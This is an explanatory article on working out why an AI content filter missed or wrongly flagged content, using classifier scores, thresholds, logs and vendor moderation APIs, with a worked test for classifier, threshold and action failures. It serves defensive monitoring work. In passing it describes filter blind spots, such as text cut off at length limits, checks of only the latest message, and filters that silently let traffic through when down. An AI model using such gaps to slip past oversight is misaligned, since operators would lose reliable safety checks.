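# Using classifier scores to find out why a content filter failed

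## How a content filter turns a score into a decision

A content filter is software that checks text or images for material its operator does not want, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon, and acts on what it finds. Companies that run AI chatbots filter both the prompts users send and the answers the model returns. Most filters rely on a classifier, a model trained on examples to tell harmful content from harmless. The classifier gives each item a score for how likely or how severe a violation is, and the filter flags the item if the score reaches a set threshold.

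When a filter makes a mistake, the classifier's score is one of the better clues to the cause. If a threat got through with a score of 0.02 against a threshold of 0.5, the classifier probably failed to recognise it. If the same threat scored 0.48, the threshold may have been too high. Fixing the first fault means retraining the model, while fixing the second means changing only the threshold.

### One message from input to action

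Consider a developer who has built a homework assistant on an OpenAI model, and a user who asks it how to shoplift. The developer can ask for moderation in the same request that asks for the answer. OpenAI then runs a separate model, omni-moderation-latest, on the user's text and on the generated answer. For each, the developer gets thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag for each category and one overall flag. OpenAI's guide gives "how to shoplift" as an example of the "illicit" category, so suppose the user's message scores 0.7 there and close to zero in every other category.

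The chatbot's model generates its answer whatever the scores are, and OpenAI asks developers to check the results before they show the answer to anyone. It also tells them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. The developer therefore decides whether to hide the answer, send it to a human reviewer, or take action on the account. To make that decision, the developer can use OpenAI's flags, for which the guide gives no thresholds, or set a threshold on the raw score. With a threshold of 0.8 for "illicit", the shoplifting question passes, even if OpenAI's own flag for it is positive. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

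OpenAI also acts on some traffic itself. For GPT-5, it sorts requests by risk and may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the user sees no text. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues, usually after seven days. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier. Some of these actions depend on a history of requests, so a single flagged request can have no visible consequence even when the system works as intended.

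### What the scores look like

An OpenAI score near 1 means that the classifier is nearly sure the input contains content in that category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for text in each category, which measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. A perfect result is 1, and the results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These results also depend on how common each harm was in the test data, so categories can be compared only loosely. Still, a low score for threatening harassment is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it may appear.

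Thirteen category scores have to be combined to reach one decision. When comparing moderation services, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, used the highest category score as the score for the whole item, so an item counted as harmful if any one category scored above the threshold.

Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, is a language model that takes in a conversation and a list of forbidden categories. It generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", with any violated categories on a second line. Before a language model produces a token (a word or a piece of one), it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for the third version, describes how to get a score from this: use the first token's probability as the probability of "unsafe", then apply a threshold. For the newer Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes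 only the written reply. A developer who keeps only that reply has no score and hasn't chosen the threshold, because a model that always writes the more likely of two words is in effect using a threshold of about 0.5.

There is more than one way to do the sum. The reply of Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, begins with "Yes" (there is a risk) or "No". Language models often have several tokens for the same word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. *Granite Guardian* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the variants among the k most probable tokens:

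score(unsafe) = sum of P(token), over the top k tokens that contain "yes"

and does the same with "no" for the safe side. The more common method takes one token for each side and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The same model and the same message can thus yield two different scores, depending on the formula.

Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service from Microsoft, rates how severe the consequences of showing content would be, not how sure the classifier is. Text gets a whole number from 0 to 7 for each of four harms (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Developers can also ask for a coarser scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels and is the only scale available for images. A score of 2 can mean that the classifier is confident the content is mild.

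Microsoft calls the levels safe, low, medium and high in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and the developer picks the level at which flagging starts. Microsoft says the default for text is medium. In one of its examples, a person writes that they are struggling with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Microsoft rates this message low, so it passes at the default setting. That is right if the filter exists to keep harmful material off a screen, but it is a miss if the operator wanted to find users in danger.

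Some newer filters produce no score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a written policy and the content, reasons through the policy in text and ends with a conclusion. Mozilla.ai's software for running the model, documented on the page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, adds a short instruction that makes the reply end in either VIOLATION or SAFE. There is no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants a stricter filter rewrites the policy. An investigator can examine the model's written reasoning instead of a score. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than this method, so numerical scores will probably remain in use for now.

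### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Google's developer lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter to show what a threshold does. One email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. With the same classifier, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

A harmful item that the filter does not flag is a miss, or false negative. A harmless item that it flags is a false alarm, or false positive. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. On Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 93.1% and a false alarm rate of 4.0% on English responses. On the multilingual test, the false alarm rate was 3.3%, but recall fell to 80.5%, so about one harmful response in five got through.

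Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The table uses invented numbers for a filter that handles 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,000 | 96% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 200 | 85% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 50 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 70 | 5 | 30% | 0.05% |

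At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 285 messages, of which 200 are harmless. The false alarm rate is only 2%, but harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones, as they do in most real traffic. Google also says that 0.5 is a poor threshold when harmful items are rare or when one kind of error is much worse than the other, although it looks like the natural choice.

Now suppose the operator runs this filter at 0.8 and a harmful message gets through with a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught it but caused 150 more false alarms. If the operator can tolerate those, the miss is a threshold failure, meaning that a different, tolerable threshold would have prevented the error with the same scores. A harmful message that scored 0.1 would have passed even at a threshold of 0.2, which causes a thousand false alarms. That is a classifier failure, an error that no tolerable threshold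 would have prevented. The distinction depends on what the operator will tolerate, which can't be determined from the scores.

### Filters with several stages

Good classifiers are expensive to run. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of classifiers that look for attacks in web traffic, puts the yearly bill for checking ten million requests a day at roughly $93,000 with one model, Jev, and $614,000 with another. Many operators therefore run a cheaper check first. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in those domains, and a slower reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, reviews only that content.

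The second stage scores only the items that the first stage forwards, so the filter's overall recall can't exceed the first stage's recall. If the first stage forwards 90% of harmful items and the second flags 95% of those, overall recall is 85.5%, and no improvement to the second stage can raise it above 90%.

How many attacks this misses in practice depends on how well the first stage ranks items. *Escalate or Close* tried several first stages in front of Jev, each forwarding the 20% of traffic that looked most suspicious. It tested them on requests that try to reach files outside the folder they are allowed to see, a kind of attack that was not in the trained models' training data. Jev alone caught 99% of these attacks. It caught 79% when the first stage was ModernBERT, a small language model, and 19% when it was a simpler model that works from short sequences of text. A set of hand-written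 rules did best as a first stage, with 97%. But with the same rules, the combined filter caught only 29% of requests that try to get around a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, as they did most harmless traffic.

*WebOverlay* (2026) found much the same with pop-ups that cover web pages. It tested a lightweight detector in front of its own model on 2,364 pages, and halving the traffic to the second stage missed roughly a third of the real pop-ups. It recommends running the second stage on every page, and using the detector to filter pages only to save capacity at peak load. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites better results from 2025 work in which the first stage was a probe, a very small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations. The probe and a language-model classifier behind it together reached most of the larger classifier's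 performance with little more compute than the probe alone. The ceiling also applies to chat messages, since it follows from the design, but the percentages for web attacks and pop-ups will not carry over.

When a missed item has no second-stage score, the first stage made the decision, so the first stage's score and threshold are the ones to examine.

### Where a failure can arise

The path from message to action can break in six places.

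1. The filter did not run. OpenAI's moderation step can fail and return an error where the scores should be, and an application that does not check for this will carry on as if the content were clean.
2. The classifier received the wrong input, or only part of it. Llama Guard 4 needs the user's message as context when it judges the chatbot's answer, so an application that sends the answer alone takes away what might have made it look harmful. OpenAI's moderation of requests that use tools covers what goes into and comes out of a tool, but not the tool's name or description.
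3. The category was not covered. In Foundry a developer can switch a category off. With Llama Guard the developer writes the list of categories, and Inan and colleagues deliberately trained the model to answer "safe" when the only violated category is missing from the list.
4. The classifier scored the item badly. It had the right input and the right category, and still gave a threat a low number or a joke a high one.
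5. The threshold was in the wrong place. This can happen through plain confusion. Microsoft's table of settings for Foundry describes "Low" as the least restrictive and "High" as the most, although "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "High" only the worst. A developer who trusts the labels will set the filter the wrong way round.
6. The action did not follow. This is an action failure: the filter flagged the item, but the intended block or review never came, or nobody had set one up. Timing can be the cause. When an application streams an answer word by word, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the answer is complete, and by then the user may have read it.

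Scores relate most directly to the fourth and fifth of these causes, the classifier and the threshold. The other causes have to be ruled out first, because several of them produce a score that looks like a classifier's mistake. For example, OpenAI's moderation model checks for hate only in text, and it returns 0 in every text-only category for an image sent without text. If a hateful image sent this way gets past a filter built on the model, the log will show a score of 0 for "hate", even though the classifier never assessed the image for hate. No threshold above zero would have flagged it.

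## What has to be logged when the filter runs

OpenAI's moderation model can return a score of 0 for a hateful image that it never assessed for hate. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the service, describes a field in the model's reply that lists, for each category, the kinds of input the score applies to. For an image sent without text, the list for "hate" should be empty. An empty list is a safer sign than a score of 0 that a category wasn't assessed. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film, harassment has an empty list but a score of 0.0012.

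Much of the information an investigator needs exists only while the filter is handling the item, so an operator who saved only the scores can't look it up later. The operator has to decide in advance what to log.

### What each field is for

Suppose a user reports that last Tuesday a chatbot explained how to make a weapon, and the operator looks up the message. The table shows a full record with invented values. The last column gives the question nobody could answer without that field.

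| Field | Example | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score for every category | Weapons 0.41, violence 0.22, hate 0.01 | How far was the message from being flagged, and in which category? |
| Threshold for every category | Weapons 0.50, violence 0.80, hate 0.50 | Should these scores have led to a flag on that day? |
| Classifier version | 3.2 | Is today's classifier the one that made the mistake? |
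| Exact input | Latest user message only, all 640 characters | Did the classifier see the harmful part and its context? |
| Stage reached | Second of two | Which stage made the decision? |
| Flag | No | Did the software apply the threshold correctly? |
| Action | None, answer shown | Did the block or review that should follow a flag take place? |
| Time | Scored at 14:02:05, answer shown at 14:02:09 | Did the score arrive before the user could read the answer? |
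| Error or timeout | None | Did the filter run at all? |

Logging only the highest score is not enough if categories have different thresholds. A message might score 0.6 for violence and 0.45 for self-harm, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4. The filter flags it for self-harm, but the flag looks like a bug if the log holds only the 0.6, which is below the violence threshold.

Thresholds also change over time, so the log should record the one in use when the filter ran. If an operator lowers a threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 after an incident, an investigator who doesn't know the old setting will think the filter should have flagged a missed message that scored 0.6, and will look for a software fault. Recording the setting as "default" doesn't help much, because it can be unclear what the default was. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the filters on its Gemini models, says the filter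 is off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a code example on the same page marks "block medium and above" as the default.

The log has to identify the exact version of the classifier that produced each score. OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, lists a dated model name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and an alias, omni-moderation-latest. The sample reply in OpenAI's guide gives only the alias in the model field. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so a log that contains only the alias will not show which version produced a score. A developer who requests the dated model can log a name that will still identify the version later. For Gemini, the name of the language model is enough, because Google does not update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released.

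The exact input has to be logged because a low score can be correct for the text the classifier received. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a default limit of 10,000 characters per text and tells developers to split longer texts. If an application instead cuts the text off at that limit, the classifier never receives a harmful passage that starts at character 12,000.

The filter may also have scored only part of the conversation, so the log has to show which part. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a filter for Azure OpenAI (OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud) that checked only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A user who spread a violent request over five messages could end with "and the last step?", which is harmless on its own. Anyone who later ran the whole conversation through the classifier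 would be scoring a different input from the one the filter checked.

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models, records how much of a request its filter checked. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, the reference for the filter, lists a count of the characters checked and a count of all the characters in the request. If the filter checked 9,000 of 12,000 characters, the counts show that 3,000 went unchecked, but not which ones.

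The log should also record the action the operator intended. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes two options for developers, "Block" and "Detect (no action)". A flagged message that goes through is expected under "Detect", which a developer might choose while testing a new setting, but is an action failure under "Block".

### What the commercial services return

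Developers who buy a filter can log only what the vendor returns. The table compares four services on the harm categories they all offer in some form, such as hate and violence.

| Service | Result for each category | Threshold in the reply | Result when an item passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Score from 0 to 1, and a flag | No | All scores |
| Google's Gemini filter | Probability score and severity score, each from 0 to 1 and with a level | No | All scores, or nothing if the filter is off |
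| Azure OpenAI filter | Severity level: safe, low, medium or high | No | Severity levels, if the developer has annotations on |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence level: none, low, medium or high | Yes, as a filter strength | Nothing, unless the developer asks for full output |

A developer who set and logged their own threshold can use OpenAI's scores to tell a classifier failure from a threshold failure. This is harder with OpenAI's own flags, because the guide doesn't give their thresholds. A developer with a large log can still narrow a threshold down. For example, if the highest unflagged score for "illicit" is 0.44 and the lowest flagged score is 0.47, the threshold probably lies between them. This assumes that OpenAI uses one fixed threshold per category and did not upgrade the model during the period the log covers.

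Google gives more detail than the other three because it scores separately how likely the content is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. Under the default method in the Gemini API, either score can trigger a block, while Google's web console uses only the probability score. A log therefore needs to include the method as well as the threshold, or readers won't be able to tell why an answer with a low probability score was blocked.

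One of Google's code samples shows the limits of such a record. The sample tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At the strictest setting, the filter blocks the answer for harassment and gives it a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31. Both count as "medium", so the loosest blocking setting, which blocks only "high", would have let the answer through. If this was a false alarm and the developer can accept the looser setting, it is a threshold failure. But the developer can't check whether it was a false alarm, because Google deletes the text of a blocked answer from its reply, and that text would show whether Gemini insulted the universe or the user.

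Google's "BLOCK_NONE" and "OFF" settings both let everything through, but only "BLOCK_NONE" returns the classifier scores, and not every customer is allowed to use it. "OFF" is the default on current models, so a developer who never changed the settings will have no scores to examine after an incident.

Azure's four levels are rougher, but they can still distinguish the two faults. No setting filters content rated "safe", so if a harmful message got that rating and the input was complete, the classifier failed. If the message was rated "low" and the filter was set to block "medium" and above, a stricter setting would have stopped it, but the extra false alarms may not have been tolerable. The levels don't show how close a message was to the next level up. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* explains that developers can get the levels even for filters they have stopped from blocking,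 so they can study a filter before turning on blocking.

By default, Bedrock returns an empty assessment for a message that passes the filter. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows this with a question about reliable cars. A developer who wants the confidence level of a harmful message that the filter missed has to request full output beforehand. The response then includes both the confidence level and the filter strength, so nobody has to look up old settings.

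Bedrock gives both the exact score and threshold only for its grounding check, which tests whether an answer is relevant to the question and supported by a source document. The filter acts when this score falls below the threshold. A log that mixes these scores with harm scores has to record whether a high or low score indicates a problem on each scale.

Some filters return only a decision, without a score. For jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules), Azure returns "detected: true" or "detected: false". For topics that a developer has banned, Bedrock returns the topic and the action the filter took. When Google blocks a prompt, it returns a reason code, which can be as vague as "OTHER". If a jailbreak gets through and the logged result is "detected: false", the classifier may have rated the prompt harmless or just below the threshold for an attack. The vendor may have a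 score that would show which, but the developer doesn't.

### Low scores and missing scores

A low score means the classifier assessed the item and found little wrong with it, while a missing score means the classifier didn't assess the item or nobody kept the result. The two are easy to confuse, especially when a database fills empty fields with zeros.

On Azure, a content filter can fail without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes ahead without it. The reply carries the normal success code, and the only sign of trouble is an error inside it with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft's page from 2024 calls the field containing this error `content_filter_result`, while the newer page calls it `content_filter_results`. A program that looks for the wrong name will find no error and treat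 the answer as checked.

With Bedrock's stand-alone check, by contrast, the developer gets an error instead of a result if the service is overloaded or unavailable, and the application has to decide whether to let the message through. Both the error and the decision then have to be logged.

A score can also be missing because the filter had already caught the item. Azure AI Content Safety lets developers keep a blocklist of terms, and Microsoft's *Text Operations* describes an option that skips the harm analysis once a text matches the list. Such a text has no severity score. If the database stores the missing score as 0, some of the worst texts in the log will look harmless.

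Suppose the filter is down for an hour and 30 harmful messages get through, each logged with a score of 0. A reviewer would count 30 classifier failures and might have the model retrained, which would not have stopped any of those messages. Leaving the score blank and logging a reason, such as "timeout" or "blocklist match", prevents this mistake.

### Logs that leave out the misses

To save space or protect privacy, an operator may log only the items that the filter flagged. The invented filter in the table of thresholds, set at 0.5, flagged 85 harmful and 200 harmless messages and missed 15 harmful ones. With a log of only the 285 flagged messages, the operator can count the false alarms but cannot calculate the recall or find out why the 15 missed messages got through.

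Logging only the messages that score above a floor makes the classifier look better than it is, even if the floor is low. With a floor of 0.2, the log grows to 1,096 messages and includes 11 of the 15 misses. All 11 scored between 0.2 and 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught them all, with up to 800 more false alarms. An investigator might well conclude that the classifier is fine and the threshold is too high. The other four misses suggest otherwise, but they scored below 0.2, so the log omits them.

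The gap also makes single complaints hard to investigate. If a user reports one of those four messages, the investigator finds no entry for it and can't tell whether it scored below 0.2 or the filter never ran, two problems with quite different remedies. One short entry for every item the filter handles is enough to tell them apart. Scores take up little space. Text takes up more and is more sensitive, but an operator who can't keep all of it can still keep a random sample of the messages that passed.

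### Text that nobody may keep or read

Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, so a developer on Azure may hold the only usable record. Other companies keep text for a limited time. The software developer Simon Willison reported in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that a judge in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included chats that users had deleted and answers sent to paying developers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The obligation ended in October, with some exceptions.

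The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention contract, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers and so had no records to preserve.

Where the contract allows it, an operator can delete the text and keep the scores, thresholds and version. An investigator can then see how far an item was from the threshold, but can't confirm that it was harmful or run it through the classifier again. The operator can also log a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. If the affected user still has a copy and its hash matches the logged one, the classifier scored the same text.

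Sometimes the text exists but staff are not allowed to read it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes checking the filter with a second model, called a correctness model. This model receives the text and the decision of the filter's classifier, and estimates how likely the decision is to be right, without anyone seeing the text. It learns from public examples with known answers, so it needs no labels from the private traffic.

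The test used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract information, instructions hidden in documents, and harmless text. Each dataset in turn stood in for unseen private traffic, and the correctness model learned from the other twelve. The guards were three open models, Granite Guardian 3.1, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. On average across the datasets, they were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time, and they missed between 46% and 59% of the harmful items.

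An observer who trusted every decision Granite Guardian made would be right 58% of the time, the same as the guard itself. The best correctness model, GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples in its prompt, judged 84% of Granite Guardian's decisions correctly, a gain of just over 25 percentage points. The largest gains for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard were 11 and 14 points. These are gains in detecting the guards' mistakes and don't make the guards themselves more accurate.

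The results varied sharply. For Qwen3Guard, the version with the best average did better than blind trust on only 6 of the 13 datasets, and an operator can't know in advance whether private traffic will resemble those 6 or the other 7. Some versions also gave a probability for each decision, but even the best of these were off by about 20 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using them to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. The probabilities were better for ranking decisions, so an operator could accept the decisions ranked most trustworthy and send the rest to a stronger automated check.

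Under stricter rules, no model may read the text either. When each text was replaced with a fingerprint of 3,072 ones and zeros, with noise added to protect privacy, most of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy rose by 1 point for Granite Guardian and 3 points for gpt-oss-safeguard, and fell by half a point for Qwen3Guard.

CorrectGuard can't show why a guard was wrong, because its correctness model receives only the text and the decision. Suppose a threat gets through at a threshold of 0.5. Whether the guard gave it 0.02 or 0.48, the correctness model receives the same threat and the same "safe", so its output can't be used to distinguish a classifier failure from a threshold failure. CorrectGuard was designed for commercial guards that return only a decision, but OpenAI and Google return scores. An operator who logged those scores could compare them with the threshold for each decision that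 the correctness model flags as wrong, without anyone reading a message. Some of the flagged decisions would be right, since between a quarter and two fifths of those flagged by the most accurate version for each guard were.

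## Comparing one item's score with the threshold

Suppose an operator has the full record of a harmful message that got past its filter. An investigator first confirms that the classifier scored the message, then compares the score, s, with t, the threshold in use at the time. If the filter has several categories, the investigator uses the score for the category that the message violates.

If the message's score s is at or above the threshold t, the filter should have flagged the message, and the fault lies in what happened after scoring. If s is below t, the filter worked as configured, and the investigator has to check whether a lower threshold would have been acceptable. The highest threshold that would have caught the message is s, so the investigator counts the false alarms it would have caused and compares that number with the most the operator tolerates.

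Let F(s) be the number of harmless messages a day that score s or higher, and T the number of false alarms a day that the operator tolerates. The test has four possible results:

- No score: the filter did not run, or nobody kept the score.
- s ≥ t: action failure.
- s < t and F(s) ≤ T: threshold failure.
- s < t and F(s) > T: classifier failure.

It is enough to check the threshold s, because any higher threshold misses the message and any lower one causes at least as many false alarms. If F(s) is greater than T, no tolerable threshold would have caught the message.

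### Four missed messages

A hypothetical filter handles 1,000,000 messages a day. At its threshold of 0.80, it raises 200 false alarms a day, and the operator tolerates at most 1,000. The operator learns of four missed messages from user complaints.

| Message | Score | False alarms a day with the threshold at that score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 900 | Threshold failure |
| B | 0.12 | 150,000 | Classifier failure |
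| C | 0.93 | Not needed | Action failure |
| D | None | Unknown | No verdict on classifier or threshold |

Catching A would have added 700 false alarms a day, which the operator could have accepted, but catching B would have produced 150 times as many false alarms as the operator tolerates.

Retraining won't necessarily fix a classifier failure, because some content is hard for anyone to place. *SIRF* (2026) describes a commercial system that screens for risky content and sorts it into Black, White and Gray, where Gray means undecided. Gray items score in the middle of the range, so no useful threshold exists for them. *SIRF* regards this as a property of the class, not a defect, and the system leaves Gray items to the process that handled them before.

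Message C scored well above the threshold and still reached the user. The investigator should first check whether the message was flagged, since a bug in the comparison would have prevented that, and then check the action and the times. There may also be no bug. Microsoft offers approved Azure customers a filter that runs asynchronously, so the user receives the text immediately and the filter's signal arrives later. Part of a harmful answer can then reach the user even though the filter flags it, and lowering the threshold would not prevent this.

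The log may contain an error that explains why D has no score, such as the one Microsoft returns when Azure's filter is down. Without such an error, the investigator can't tell whether the filter was down or the record was lost. Running D through the classifier now would give an uncertain estimate of the score it would have received, but wouldn't explain why the score is missing.

### Counting the false alarms

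Finding the figure of 900 for message A takes some work because the log doesn't mark which messages are harmless. The operator knows about the first 200 from reviewing flagged messages, but the other 700 are among the messages that passed.

Suppose 800 messages a day score at least 0.74 but less than 0.80. Reviewers read a random 200 of them and judge 175 (87.5%) to be harmless. That suggests about 700 of the 800 are harmless, give or take 40. Adding the 200 existing false alarms gives a total of 860 to 940, which is below 1,000, so the conclusion about A holds. If only 600 messages had scored in that range, reviewers wouldn't have needed to read any, because even if all 600 were harmless, the total would have been only 800 false alarms.

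Investigators should not estimate the number of false alarms at a threshold by drawing a line between two other thresholds with known figures, because false alarms rise in steps as the threshold falls, and the steps can be large. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports this mistake in public code for testing guardrails that work by text similarity. For one very simple classifier, the code gave a false alarm rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but direct counting gave 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. Counting changed the false alarm rate in 19 of the 21 set-ups.

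The count also has to come from the operator's own traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of five monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. If A's investigator had counted false alarms in a public collection and the operator's own traffic produced twice as many, the true figure would be 1,800, and A would be a classifier failure.

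### Why distance from the threshold misleads

A scored only 0.06 below the threshold, but that distance alone does not make it a threshold failure. The number of harmless messages that score within the gap also matters. In this filter there are 700 a day. In another filter the same gap could contain 7 or 70,000, and with 70,000 the classifier would be at fault.

A small reduction in the threshold can add more false alarms than a large one. When *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) lowered the threshold of its malicious speech classifier from 0.50 to 0.20, the false alarm rate stayed at 0.15%, while the share of malicious recordings it missed fell from 2.33% to 2.00%. Lowering the threshold by another 0.10 tripled the false alarm rate to 0.45%. On that test set, an operator using 0.50 could have caught a recording that scored 0.20 without any extra false alarms, but an operator using 0.20 would have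 had to accept more of them to catch one that scored 0.10, even though that score was much closer to the threshold.

Distance also misleads because a score need not be a probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the content is harmful, so that 74% of all messages scoring 0.74 are harmful:

P(harmful | score = s) = s, for every s

The invented filter is far from calibrated. If it were calibrated, about a quarter of the messages scoring between 0.74 and 0.80 would be harmless, but the reviewers found that seven eighths were.

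Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration for nine guard models. They used the model's confidence in its own answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe", and sorted the answers into bands by confidence. In each band they took the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, with more weight for bands that contain more answers:

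ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

A calibration error above 10% usually counts as poor. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their answers with 90% to 100% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified. A score of 0.02 from such a model therefore doesn't mean that the item has a 2% chance of being harmful.

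More recently, Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. A method called temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It turns each score into log-odds, divides by a constant and turns the result back into a score:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/c)), where z = ln(s / (1 − s))

The constant c, or temperature, ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 2.7, the invented filter's threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.63, message A's score from 0.74 to 0.60, and message B's from 0.12 to 0.32. A's distance from the threshold halves, and B's shrinks from 0.68 to 0.30. But every message keeps its place in the order, so catching A still causes 900 false alarms, catching B still causes 150,000, and the test's results don't change.

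Good calibration can't replace the count either. If the scores are calibrated, 26% of messages scoring 0.74 are harmless, but that could be 26 messages or 26,000. A well-calibrated classifier can also be bad at finding harm. Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but missed the largest share of harmful items, 54%.

Developers can't always tell whether a vendor's scores are calibrated. In May 2024, a Microsoft employee answering a developer's question wrote that OpenAI's moderation scores should not be read as probabilities (navba-MSFT, 2024, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*). That September, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that "more accurately represent the probability" of a violation. The version on OpenAI's developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation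 API with a new multimodal moderation model*, added that thresholds should work very similarly with future models, though OpenAI's current guide warns that they may need recalibration. OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet gives no calibration error. A developer who wants to read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of a violation should first check the scores against labelled messages from their own service.

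Even then, a probability of violation doesn't measure severity. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on the same forum, a developer asked whether a score of 50% for sexual content meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt, which is impossible to tell from the score alone.

### The same test for a false alarm

When the filter flags a harmless message, the investigator reverses the test by finding the threshold that would have let the message through and counting the additional harmful messages that threshold would miss. Suppose the example filter gives a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller a score of 0.82 and blocks it. A threshold just above 0.82 would have let the question through, along with 30 harmful messages a day that the filter now catches. If the operator would accept up to 50 more misses a day, this is a threshold failure. If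 the question had scored 0.97 and letting it through meant 400 more misses a day, it would be a classifier failure.

This count is easier than the one for a miss because the filter already flags every harmful message that a higher threshold would let through, so reviewers know where to look. If the nurse's question scored below 0.80, something other than the score blocked it, perhaps a blocklist that contains the drug's name.

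Some false alarms come from text that resembles harmful content. According to OpenAI, a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content that was requested. In one of Hu's examples, a person says that coming out to their parents was the hardest thing they ever did, but also the most freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the sentence, while Gemma-2-9B correctly did not. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and its confidence on harmless items exceeded its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. Many of its false alarms must have had high scores, so a slightly higher threshold would not have prevented them.

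Anthropic had a similar problem with filters it built to stop its models from helping people make weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false alarm rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms while resisting attacks equally well. This suggests the classifier was the main cause, since raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms only by letting more attacks through. It doesn't establish the cause for any particular question, which could still have scored just above the threshold.

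### Who decides what is tolerable

The verdict on A depends on the chosen limit of 1,000 false alarms a day, and real operators choose very different limits. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of newer Anthropic classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the same rate as 1,000 in a million. *Gate AI* (2026), which tests a detector for attacks on language models, allows 1%, because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly that level. It calls the limit "a deployment choice, not a theoretical constant". The security company CrowdStrike counts alerts instead of using a percentage. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes its detector for suspicious searches of a company's user directory, which has one setting with fewer than one false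 alarm a day per customer and another with fewer than half that.

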